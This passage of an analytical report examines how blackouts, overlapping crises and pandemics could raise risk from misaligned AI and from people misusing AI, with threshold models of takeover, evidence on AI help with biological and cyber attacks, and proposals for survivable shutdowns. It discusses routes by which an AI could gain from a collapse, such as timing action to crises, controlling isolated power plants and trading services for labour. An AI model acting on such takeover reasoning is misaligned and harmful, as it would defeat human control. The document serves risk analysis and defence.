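| Most of the world, several months | Mass starvation without preparation | Nearly all data centres shut down |
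| Most of the world, but the AI has its own power and robots | Mass starvation without preparation | Some data centres carry on |

The threshold model described earlier can express this. Suppose a blackout removes a share $s$ of society's resistance $R$ and a share $a$ of the AI's capability $A$. The AI can take over if

$$\frac{A}{R} > \frac{1-s}{1-a}$$

A blackout helps the AI if the share of resistance society loses, $s$, is greater than the share of capability the AI loses, $a$. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a regional blackout reduces society's resistance by 20% and doesn't affect the AI, the AI can win with 80% of the strength it would normally need. If a wider blackout reduces society's resistance by the same 20% but halves the AI's capability, the AI needs to start with 1.6 times the strength it would normally need. The most dangerous kind of blackout is probably a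 long regional one.

The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, in the east, the west and Texas. If the eastern grid failed for several weeks, officials in Washington would face a national emergency while data centres in Texas kept running. That would require damage to spread across most of the eastern grid and stay unrepaired, and the Iberian blackout gives little reason to expect that from an ordinary accident.

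A global blackout lasting months would shut down almost any present-day AI. A copy stored on disk might still run years later, but somebody would have to restart it. Survivors might well want to, because an AI that knew how to make fertiliser and repair turbines would be extremely useful to people who had lost most of their engineers. They might also give it a lot of control, so a misaligned AI could benefit more from the recovery than from the blackout.

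### The conditions for doing without people

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) list four things an AI would need to threaten human extinction. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control of physical systems that could bring it about, the ability to persuade people to help while concealing what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. They consider such a threat very hard to create, but they don't rule it out.

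The first condition is arguably too strict, because an AI that wanted land and energy might kill people without aiming for extinction. The last condition is more convincing. People are numerous and live almost everywhere, so to kill everyone, an AI would probably have to keep acting long after society collapsed. If it shut down along with the grid, the survivors could rebuild.

Takeover is different, because rulers normally depend on the people they rule. An AI could control a country while human engineers ran its power stations, as long as they did what it wanted. It would then have good reason to prevent a global blackout. It would gain more from a society that was divided or badly governed but still had electricity.

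Dedicated power plants could change this, though perhaps less than it first appears. A data centre with its own gas turbines doesn't need the grid, but it needs a pipeline, and many pipelines need electricity to move the gas. A nuclear plant can run for a year and a half or more without new fuel, although it needs skilled staff every day. Solar panels and batteries depend least on outside supplies, but powering a large data centre with them would take an enormous area, which would be hard to defend.

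If such a plant were the only working power station in a region during a blackout, an AI that controlled it could also offer people clean water, refrigeration and hospital care in return for labour and protection. The AI wouldn't need robots at first, because hungry people would have reason to work for it. This is speculative, but it is one way an AI that depends on people could still gain from a collapse.

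Robots would matter most if an AI tried to operate without people. Keeping one data centre and its power plant running is a much smaller job than replacing the chip industry, with its thousands of suppliers, and an AI might not need new chips for some time. If it could replace none of its servers, about 60% would still work after ten years at a 5% annual failure rate, but only about 11% at a 20% rate. With reliable hardware and enough robots to do the repairs, an AI might have a decade to build its own chip industry.

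A global blackout could therefore go from hurting a rogue AI to helping it. While AI needs human industry, losing that industry hurts the AI at least as badly as it hurts people, and some people have proposed shutting down electricity to stop a rogue AI. Once an AI had its own power and enough robots to maintain itself, the same blackout would disable its opponents and leave it running. A reasonable test of how close AI is to that point would be how long a data centre and its power plant could run with all staff locked out and no deliveries.

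## Whether separate crises make each other worse

A country that could get through a long blackout might not get through one during a food shortage. Studies of blackouts, poor harvests and wars mostly examine them one at a time, so they may understate how weak a society could become. If crises tend to arrive together, or do more damage when they coincide, a misaligned AI would have more good opportunities to cause harm than we would expect from the odds of each crisis separately.

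### Coincidence and overload

Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a food crisis each year and a 10% chance of a major blackout. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of years. But if a food crisis raises the chance of a blackout to 30%, perhaps because hungry engineers stop coming to work, both happen in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of years. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one year with both rises from 26% to 60%.

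Crises can also coincide because they share a cause. Suppose a war abroad pushes up food and fuel prices in one year in five. In those years each crisis has a 30% chance, and in all other years it has a 5% chance. Each still happens in 10% of years overall, but they coincide in

$$0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 2\%$$

of years, although neither has any effect on the other. Someone who knew only the dates might conclude that food crises cause blackouts, and expect a grain reserve to protect the grid.

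Crises with unrelated causes can do more harm together than separately if the same people have to respond to both. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of emergency work at a time. It could fully respond to a flood that needs 60 units, or to an epidemic that needs 60. If both happen at once, they need 120 units, and 20 go unmet. If the epidemic also makes a fifth of the responders too sick to work, capacity falls to 80 and 40 units go unmet, although the remaining responders could still have handled either crisis alone.

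Whether one crisis makes another worse depends on timing and on how specialised the work is. If flood repairs can wait until an epidemic is over, there may be no shortfall. The two crises also don't compete for workers if the army repairs flood defences while nurses treat the sick.

### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

The best-known framework for polycrisis comes from the Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre. It separates slow stresses, which make a system vulnerable, from the triggers that turn that vulnerability into a crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks spent years buying opaque securities backed by overpriced houses. The collapse of Lehman Brothers then set off a wave of defaults. Triggers are largely random, but researchers can track stresses because they build up slowly and over wide areas.

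One stress can weaken several systems. An ageing population, for example, raises the cost of health care and shrinks the workforce that pays for it. A single trigger can also cause more than one crisis, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in energy and food.

Stresses are easy to find once a crisis has happened, so forecasts are a better test of the framework. In 2026 the Cascade Institute warned that the fertiliser shortage caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably coincide with an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. It put the chance of an El Niño at 80% and the chance of an extreme one at 25%, and said that little could prevent the overlap during that year's growing season. FAO forecast only a slightly smaller cereal harvest, which counts somewhat against the warning, but fertiliser shortages take time to have their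 full effect, and an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of work to research on disasters that could kill a tenth of humanity. The paper adds amplification to the usual factors of hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. For example, COVID-19 spread quickly partly because the number of air passengers had doubled between 2000 and 2019, to 4 billion a year.

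They argue that the world has become more vulnerable to very large shocks because it is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. Connections do help with small shocks, since a country with a bad harvest can import food. They compare this trade-off to a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

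The framework also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but the planet would warm very quickly if the spraying stopped. A government that put an AI system in charge of food rations during a famine could also create a latent risk. The system might work well for years after the famine, and the danger would appear only when officials tried to take the job back.

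Arnscheidt and colleagues say the framework isn't a complete causal model, and nobody could use it to calculate how much a famine adds to the risk from AI. But it does explain why that amount might depend on decisions people made in an earlier crisis.

### What COVID-19 did to everything else

COVID-19 put almost every government in the same position as the government with 100 units of capacity. The figures below come from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, NHS England, the World Food Programme, the US Government Accountability Office and the New York police.

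| Function | What happened | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination, worldwide | Coverage with three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021 | 84% in 2023 |
| Tuberculosis diagnosis, worldwide | Newly diagnosed cases fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020 | Above the old level by 2022 |
| Planned hospital treatment, England | The waiting list was 4.6 million just before the pandemic | It kept growing, to 7.8 million in September 2023 |
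| Food aid from the World Food Programme | The number of people helped rose from 97 million in 2019 to about 115 million in 2020 | No fall to recover from, but need grew as well |
| Inspection of drug factories by the American regulator | Nearly all foreign inspections stopped in March 2020 | Total inspections were still about a third below the 2019 level in 2023 |
| Policing, New York | About a fifth of uniformed officers were off sick at the peak in April 2020 | Most were back within about a month |

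The losses varied widely. Police officers returned to work as soon as they were well, and there was less for them to do in the meantime. Nivette and colleagues found that recorded crime fell by more than a third on average in 27 cities under stay-at-home orders. Food aid expanded, though the number of people in acute hunger grew from 135 million in 2019 to 193 million in 2021. COVID-19 wasn't the only cause. Wars also disrupted vaccination, and England's waiting list had already been growing for years.

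Hospitals recovered slowly in part because they had to clear a backlog as well as replace staff. Suppose a hospital can treat 100 patients a month and 98 new ones arrive. If an epidemic halves its capacity for six months, 288 patients are left waiting. Once back at full capacity, the hospital can treat only two more patients a month than arrive, so it needs twelve years to clear the backlog. If only 90 new patients arrived each month, the backlog would be 240, and the hospital would clear it in two years. A little spare capacity can therefore greatly shorten the time a society stays under strain.

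Of these functions, factory inspection is the closest to the work of an AI regulator. Patients complain when a hospital cancels their operations, but hardly anyone notices a missed inspection until something goes wrong. Meanwhile, the companies being inspected may keep working through the crisis. Programmers could work from home in 2020, and OpenAI published GPT-3, then its largest language model, that May. But people can also test AI models from home, so a pandemic would probably do less damage to AI oversight than it did to drug inspection. Remote testing would help less in a crisis that cut off electricity or the regulator's budget.

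COVID-19 also gives some reason to doubt that overlapping crises lead easily to collapse. The pandemic killed millions and strained health care, trade and public finances at the same time, yet most governments kept working.

### Fatigue and practice

People may tire of responding to crises and so respond less well to each new one. Petherick and colleagues examined surveys from 14 countries during 2020 and found that people kept less distance from one another as the year went on, but wore masks more. This suggests that people tire mainly of demanding precautions. They might therefore keep up easy precautions against AI, such as checking that a caller is who they claim to be, but object to switching off a system that runs their deliveries.

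Jørgensen and colleagues followed eight Western countries and found that people felt more fatigued when pandemic restrictions were longer and stricter. People who felt more fatigued also trusted their government less. That could matter beyond the pandemic, because Stauffer and colleagues identify the loss of trust and cooperation as one of the main ways hazards escalate. But fatigue may not have caused the distrust, since people who already disliked the government probably found its rules more tiring.

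A crisis can also prepare people for the next one. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease like COVID-19, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020. The country had five years to learn from a small outbreak before it faced a similar emergency.

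Even when two crises are similar, the first is useful practice only if a society has time to restock, repair and change its rules before the second. Hurricane Irma damaged Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and relief supplies went to other islands that Irma had hit harder. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico two weeks later, and about 3,000 people died.

Sometimes one crisis reduces another. Influenza almost disappeared in the winter of 2020–21 because the measures against COVID-19 also stopped it from spreading. Anyone who counts only the harmful interactions between crises will overstate how much worse they make each other.

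### Pattern or coincidence

The idea of polycrisis has many critics. Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, reports that some, mostly in the political centre and on the right, call it just a fancy buzzword. On this view, many things always go wrong at once, and people who look for connections will find them. Others say the word only renames ordinary history. Fourteenth-century Europe had famine, plague and the Hundred Years' War, and in the 1970s a war in the Middle East led to an oil shortage that worsened inflation and unemployment.

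Crises interacted in the past, but that is hardly an argument that they don't interact now. The critics are right, though, that the word "polycrisis" often adds little. Lawrence, who helped develop the Cascade Institute's framework, complains in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* that loose use of the term gets in the way of knowledge. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025), a mathematical treatment, counts any set of events with at least two growing components as a polycrisis. Taken literally, this would include two unrelated crises. Rakowski et al. (2025) describe a growth in academic publications, which is evidence of interest in the subject but not of more entangled crises.

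The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) describes a count of shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, including floods, currency crises and terrorist attacks. Shocks increasingly hit the same country in the same year until about 2000, after which the trend levelled off or reversed in most regions. In Asia, up to 75% of shocks coincided with others, compared with 25% in the rich countries of the OECD.

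The count doesn't compare these figures with what chance would produce. If two unrelated kinds of shock each hit a country in 20% of years, they coincide in 4% of years. If each becomes twice as common, they coincide in 16%. So coincidences would have multiplied as shocks became more frequent, or as officials recorded more of them, even if no shock affected another. The count also ignores severity, so a storm that killed ten people counts as much as one that killed thousands.

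Better tests exist for particular kinds of crisis:

- **Debt.** *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) keeps the number of debt scares in each country the same but shuffles their dates. Real scares bunch together more than shuffled ones. The three largest bunches each involved eleven countries and came during the Lehman collapse, the market rout that followed it, and COVID-19. A shared shock probably explains much of the bunching, but the test can't separate this from one country's trouble spreading to the next.
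- **Banking.** *Empirical facts characterizing banking crises* (2019) covers more than 200 years and finds that crises aren't randomly scattered over time in almost any country. This concerns repeated crises in one place, and a single crisis that lasted several years could produce the same pattern.
- **Floods and epidemics.** *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) counts how often one kind of event follows another and compares the total with chance. It finds evidence that floods have triggered epidemics since the 1950s.
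- **Disasters and war.** Schleussner and colleagues used the same method for the years 1980 to 2010. About 9% of armed conflicts worldwide began around the time of a climate-related disaster, and about 23% did so in countries with deep ethnic divisions. They found no sign that disasters directly trigger wars.

Some crises coincide more often than they would by chance. The evidence for this is strongest for crises of the same kind, or for pairs with an obvious physical link, such as floods and the diseases that floodwater spreads. There is much weaker evidence that crises in general are becoming more closely linked.

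### Adding a misaligned AI

The models of food, trade and power networks discussed earlier leave out misaligned AI, and Bales's account of an AI polycrisis includes it but isn't quantitative. Arnscheidt and colleagues write that research on how risk emerges from the global system has rarely covered hazards other than climate change, such as advanced AI.

An AI would be difficult to add to these models because, unlike a flood, it could choose when to act and might wait for an epidemic. In the example of the food crisis and the blackout, an AI in service for one year has a 3% chance of seeing both at once if the crises are linked. If they are independent but the AI stays in service for ten years, the chance is almost 10%. How long developers keep a misaligned AI in service could therefore matter more than whether crises cause one another.

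A model would also need to include how much the response to AI depends on people who are busy with other emergencies. A flood takes up almost none of the time of the few specialists who test AI models, but it could take up much of the time of police and ministers, who would have to act on the specialists' findings. A large cyberattack would occupy many of the same security staff who would have to track down a rogue AI. Governments could measure this overlap fairly easily by checking which of their AI and cybersecurity staff they moved to other work during the pandemic, and for how long.

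## Whether people misusing AI gain from a strained world

Security staff busy with one emergency may miss an ordinary criminal using AI as well as a rogue AI. The criminal probably needs the distraction more. A superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect could get past the defenses of a society in good order, while a terrorist group with an AI model still has few members, little money and police looking for it. The damage such a group does depends largely on how fast its victims notice the attack, treat the injured and repair what broke. An attacker who only wants to do harm can also time an attack more easily, because a few days of strain may be enough.

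Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes several catastrophes that start with human decisions. In one, hackers backed by a rogue state attack a country's financial system. The damage spreads through AI systems in banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin considers such stories quite plausible but not very severe, because most have no obvious path to existential catastrophe, the exception being the spread of dangerous weapons. He says these ratings rest on intuition. If they are right, most misuse could become existential only by destroying a society that was already weak. Strain could then be close to necessary for the worst outcome, even though the attack could happen anywhere.

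### Biological attack

A contagious disease spreads whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose an outbreak starts with $N_0$ infected people. Each infects $R$ others until doctors detect the outbreak, and $r$ others afterwards, where $r$ is below 1. If detection comes after $n$ rounds of infection, the total number infected is

$$N_0\left(\frac{R^{n+1}-1}{R-1} + R^n\,\frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

The first term counts the people infected before detection and the second counts those infected later. With 10 people at the start, an $R$ of 2.5 and five days between rounds, the totals are roughly:

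| Outbreak detected after | Good response ($r$ = 0.8) | Weaker response ($r$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13,800 | 26,000 |
| 40 days | 86,500 | 163,000 |

A ten-day delay multiplies total infections by about six, and the weaker response nearly doubles them, so a country with both problems has almost twelve times as many. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores immunity, so it works only while a small share of the population has caught the disease.

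If strain pushed $r$ above 1, the outbreak would keep growing after detection, and a disease that a healthy country could contain would become an epidemic. But a more contagious disease could cause an epidemic in a healthy country too. The good response in the table cuts transmission by 68%, so an infected person who would otherwise infect four others still infects about 1.3. COVID-19 spread through many rich countries that weren't in crisis when it arrived. Some kinds of strain would slow a disease, since people travel less when there is no fuel.

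It is less clear how much AI would help someone start such an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on beginners. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

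So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that text doesn't.

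Those models are now over a year old. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-1. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

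Anthropic came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but isn't convinced that the tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. He quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed their research task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging which ideas were new. Anthropic's judgement about CB-1 concerns a later model and people with some training, so it doesn't contradict the trial. It is also a company's assessment of its own product, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same model would be.

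Strain seems likely to make a biological attack worse. There is strong evidence that late detection and a weak response make epidemics worse, whatever started them. But there is very little evidence about how strain would affect an attack that depended on AI, because no such attack is publicly known.

### Cyberattack

Criminals adapted to COVID-19 quickly, but it is less clear that they attacked more. Microsoft reported in June 2020 that they had mostly added pandemic-themed lures to existing campaigns, and that the total malware it detected had hardly changed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 790,000 complaints in 2020, 69% more than in 2019. But people were also doing much more online, and complaints rose again in 2021 as life became more normal.

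The case that attacks did more harm during the pandemic is somewhat stronger. Ireland's health service had to shut down its computer systems in May 2021, after criminals had spent eight weeks inside its network. Hospitals cancelled appointments, and full recovery took about four months. But an independent review put much of the blame on old equipment and a long-standing lack of security staff. Those weaknesses existed before COVID-19, so they don't count as strain.

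A ransomware attack in San Diego the same month shows more directly why spare capacity matters. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments*, studied two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by about a third, and the median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes. If those departments had already been full, the attack would probably have done much more harm.

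The evidence from war is also mixed. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainians relied on. In December 2023 a cyberattack on the country's largest mobile operator cut off about 24 million customers. Ukraine's computer emergency team handled about 2,200 incidents in 2022 and 4,300 in 2024, yet the number it classed as serious fell from over a thousand to about 60. A country under severe strain can evidently get better at stopping hackers. But Ukraine had foreign help and years of practice, and Russia could destroy power stations with missiles instead of hacking them, so Ukraine's experience doesn't show that war makes countries safer from hackers.

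AI has become much better at hacking since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model took over a whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The takeover involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network in 3 of 10.

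The first network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But a company whose security team is ill or busy with another emergency might be much like that test network. On this evidence alone, strain could matter a great deal, because it could turn hard targets into ones the model can already beat.

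AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, weakens that argument. AISI built a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which are on for ordinary users. Even so, if models keep improving this fast, attackers may soon have little need to wait for a crisis.

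Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid many more successful attacks.

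Strain adds to the advantage AI gives attackers when it slows repairs. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a security update and attackers take 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If a crisis delays the update by 15 days, the company is exposed for 25. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 2 days, the company is exposed for 28 days without a crisis and 43 days with one. In this example, AI adds 18 days of exposure, slightly more than the 15 added by the crisis.

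Attackers seem to have begun to use this advantage. In early November, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase, although the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was predicting an unprecedented rise in incidents. Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Basic practice takes staff and money, so organisations in trouble may put it off. But attackers found these weaknesses even though Britain was working fairly normally.

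Strain therefore makes the threat from cyberattacks worse too, though attacks can clearly happen without it. There is moderate evidence that strain increases the harm an attack does, and weak evidence that it increases the number of attacks.

### Disinformation

People in a disaster need information urgently and can't easily check it, so false claims might do more harm than usual. In early 2020 a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol protected against COVID-19. Many people drank bootleg alcohol containing methanol, and over 700 died of alcohol poisoning in about seven weeks, compared with 66 in the previous year. Nobody seems to have planned this, but it shows how deadly a false belief can be when people are frightened.

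Experiments during the pandemic found much smaller effects. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues showed people in Britain and America false claims about vaccines (*Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Vaccination Intent*, 2021). The share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about 6 percentage points compared with people who saw accurate information. Greene and Murphy had 3,746 people read invented news stories about COVID-19 (*Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*, 2021). A story about faults in a contact-tracing app made people 5% less willing to download it, while some other stories had no measurable effect on people's plans.

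Both experiments measured intentions, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. About 54% of the Britons in the first one said beforehand that they would definitely take a vaccine, but roughly 90% of Britons aged 12 and over eventually took one. On the other hand, both experiments tested brief exposure, and a real campaign could repeat its claims for months.

To show that strain makes disinformation more effective, researchers would also need a comparison with calmer times. The closest is probably *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which found no meaningful link between seeing Russian posts before the 2016 American election and changes in people's attitudes or votes. A null result in 2016 and small effects in 2020 are weak evidence that strain makes people easier to mislead, because the studies differ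 in so many other ways.

False claims can also hinder recovery. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, rumours spread that the American disaster agency was seizing land and withholding help. The agency briefly stopped some door-to-door work in North Carolina because of threats against its staff. A pause of a few days is a small harm, but it could be serious during an epidemic, when health workers have to find infected people quickly.

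Blackouts may partly protect people from disinformation by limiting internet access. During the Iberian blackout in 2025, false stories blamed a Russian cyberattack, but many people were listening to battery-powered radios instead of using the internet. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw traffic fall by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal. No published study appears to have measured whether the rumours changed what anyone did.

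AI can produce false stories cheaply, and Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing. But matching human writers is a limited advantage if disinformation written by humans has little effect. A strained world probably makes the harm from disinformation worse, though the evidence is weak and the measured effects are small.

### Whether strain creates attackers

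Strain could also increase the number of people who want to do harm. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* (2024) reports that over 90% of terrorist attacks in 2023, and 98% of deaths from them, happened in countries with armed conflicts. The figures suggest that there are many more attackers where states are failing, but they don't show how many of them strain creates, because war and terrorism can each cause the other.

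Most of those attackers use guns and ordinary bombs, and a failing state is a bad place to learn anything more difficult. Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul after the city's defences collapsed, and controlled it for about three years. A storeroom there held hospital machines containing highly radioactive cobalt, but the group seems never to have used the cobalt, apparently because it lacked the knowledge or the will.

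The best-known chemical and biological attacks of recent decades happened in rich, stable countries. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with educated followers, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in America, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a government laboratory had sent them. So attackers don't need the world to be under strain, and they may do better when it isn't.

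Strain is more worrying when it affects people who already have the skills to build weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, many of its weapons scientists went unpaid. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less willing, which suggests money was part of the reason. AI may be more useful to such people than to beginners. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists because their work could have supported biological weapons development.

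AI could also make up for skills that are lost in a crisis, when more people may have a motive to attack. Suppose a crisis doubles the number of people who want to carry out a serious attack, but closed universities and broken supply chains cut the share who are able to from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. The number of capable attackers then halves. If AI restores the share to 1 in 100, there are instead twice as many capable attackers as before the crisis.

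An AI model can't replace everything a crisis takes away. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory, so their study didn't test setting one up or obtaining materials, which is much of what a failing state would make harder. Hackers need far less equipment and material, and they can attack a rich country from a poor one. Strain therefore seems most likely to increase the number of capable attackers in the case of cyberattacks, and most likely to reduce it in the case of biological attacks.

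Attackers also need access to a capable model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer. A company has to pay people to check applications and watch for abuse, so a developer close to bankruptcy might enforce these controls less strictly. The controls also don't restrict models that anyone can download, and the British agency says attackers already use cheap, capable ones.

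## Whether preparing for other disasters lowers the risk from AI

If a strained society gives attackers and misaligned AIs more opportunities, reducing the strain should remove some of those opportunities. Governments have good reasons to store food and protect power grids even if AI never becomes dangerous, so any reduction in the risk from AI would be an added benefit. These measures could still be a poor use of money meant to reduce that risk if measures aimed directly at AI would achieve much more.

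Most of the resilience measures that Bengio and colleagues list come from experience with disasters that had nothing to do with AI. It is useful to ask which measures would be worth having in a world without AI:

| Measure | Use in a world without AI | Use against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Harvest failures and wars | Officials have less reason to put an AI in charge of rations |
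| Backup power for hospitals and water pumps | Storms and equipment faults | Fewer people die if leaders shut down the grid |
| Disease monitoring and stocks of medicine | Epidemics | An engineered disease does less damage |
| Offline copies of important data | Ransomware and accidents | Companies can rebuild systems that an AI has taken over |
| Physical off switches at power stations | Some cyberattacks | People can cut an AI's power whatever its software does |
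| Robots that stop without regular human authorisation | Very little | An AI can't use them for long |

The first four are general resilience, and the last two are mainly protection against AI. General resilience is still useful even if people turn out to be wrong about AI.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Leaders who believed that an AI was taking over might want to shut down the internet or the power grid, but they would hesitate if this would starve their own citizens. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that preparation makes leaders more likely to order a shutdown when they need to, because they know that people will still have food, medicine and a working government. Preparation also makes the threat of a shutdown more credible, which may deter an AI that would otherwise expect people to back down.

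He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He adds that no state has acted on their findings. He also wants governments to protect medical supplies and consider what would happen to a cold country that lost its natural gas in midwinter.

The argument about leaders can be written as a simple rule. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the number of people a takeover would kill, and $C$ the number a shutdown would kill. If the shutdown always works, a leader who wants to minimise deaths should order it when

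$$qL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an AI takeover would kill all 100 million people in a country, and a shutdown would kill 20 million. The leader should then order the shutdown only if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being real. If preparation cuts the shutdown's death toll to 2 million, the threshold falls to 2%.

Preparation deters an AI to the extent that it lowers the AI's chance of success. In the earlier calculation, an AI with a 20% chance of taking over had to value winning at least 4 times as much as it feared losing for an attempt to be worthwhile. If a credible ability to shut it down cuts that chance to 10%, the minimum rises to 9 times. But this works only on an AI that knows about the preparations and has something to lose. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has less to lose and may try anyway.

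Much of the research on feeding people after a catastrophe concerns a darkened sky, after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, when most factories would still work. Bacteria that live on natural gas can make protein without sunlight, but only in a factory with electricity, so they would be of little use if leaders had shut down the grid. For a shutdown of a few weeks, storing ordinary food close to the people who need it would help more. For a longer one, people would need plans for farming and transport without industry, because crop yields would fall as farmers ran out of fuel and fertiliser.

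### False alarms, speed and independent AI

Gruetzemacher leaves aside how people would detect an incident and confirm it was real, so his argument doesn't deal with false alarms. Suppose the country in the example gets ten alarms over the years, each with a 5% chance of being real. Without preparation, its leaders ignore them all. There is a 40% chance that at least one is real, so about 40 million people die on average. With preparation, the leaders shut the country down ten times, which kills 20 million people.

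The prepared country does better on average, but about 95% of its shutdowns are responses to false alarms. Voters probably wouldn't accept a third. People might refuse to obey the order or elect someone who had promised never to give it. A hostile government could also fake an alarm to make its rival shut down. Better ways to tell real alarms from false ones would therefore make preparation much more valuable.

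Another difficulty, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges in a footnote, is that some incidents could happen faster than people can make decisions. Stored food doesn't help a leader who hears about the takeover too late. An automatic shutdown switch would be faster, but Gruetzemacher points out that preparation can't make it more likely to operate, since nobody has to authorise it. However, somebody has to agree to install the switch, and they would probably be more willing if preparation meant that an accidental shutdown wouldn't kill anyone.

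A takeover could also be too gradual to set off an alarm. The officials in *AI 2027* could probably still switch off Agent-5 when it is ready for a coup, but they trust it too much to want to, and food reserves would not change that decision.

A shutdown, like a global blackout, would hurt people more than an AI that had its own power supply and robots. Gruetzemacher separately proposes measures to stop AI from reaching that point. Robots would need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, and hardware would enforce this so that software couldn't override it. Every large power source would have a physical off switch, and restarting it would take two people.

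The idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around, so that people don't have to outwit it. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems that are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence. He accepts that the AI could still try to manipulate people, which is a problem if two people hold the keys. He also wants experts to draw up a complete list of the conditions that would keep recovery possible, and says it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large job.

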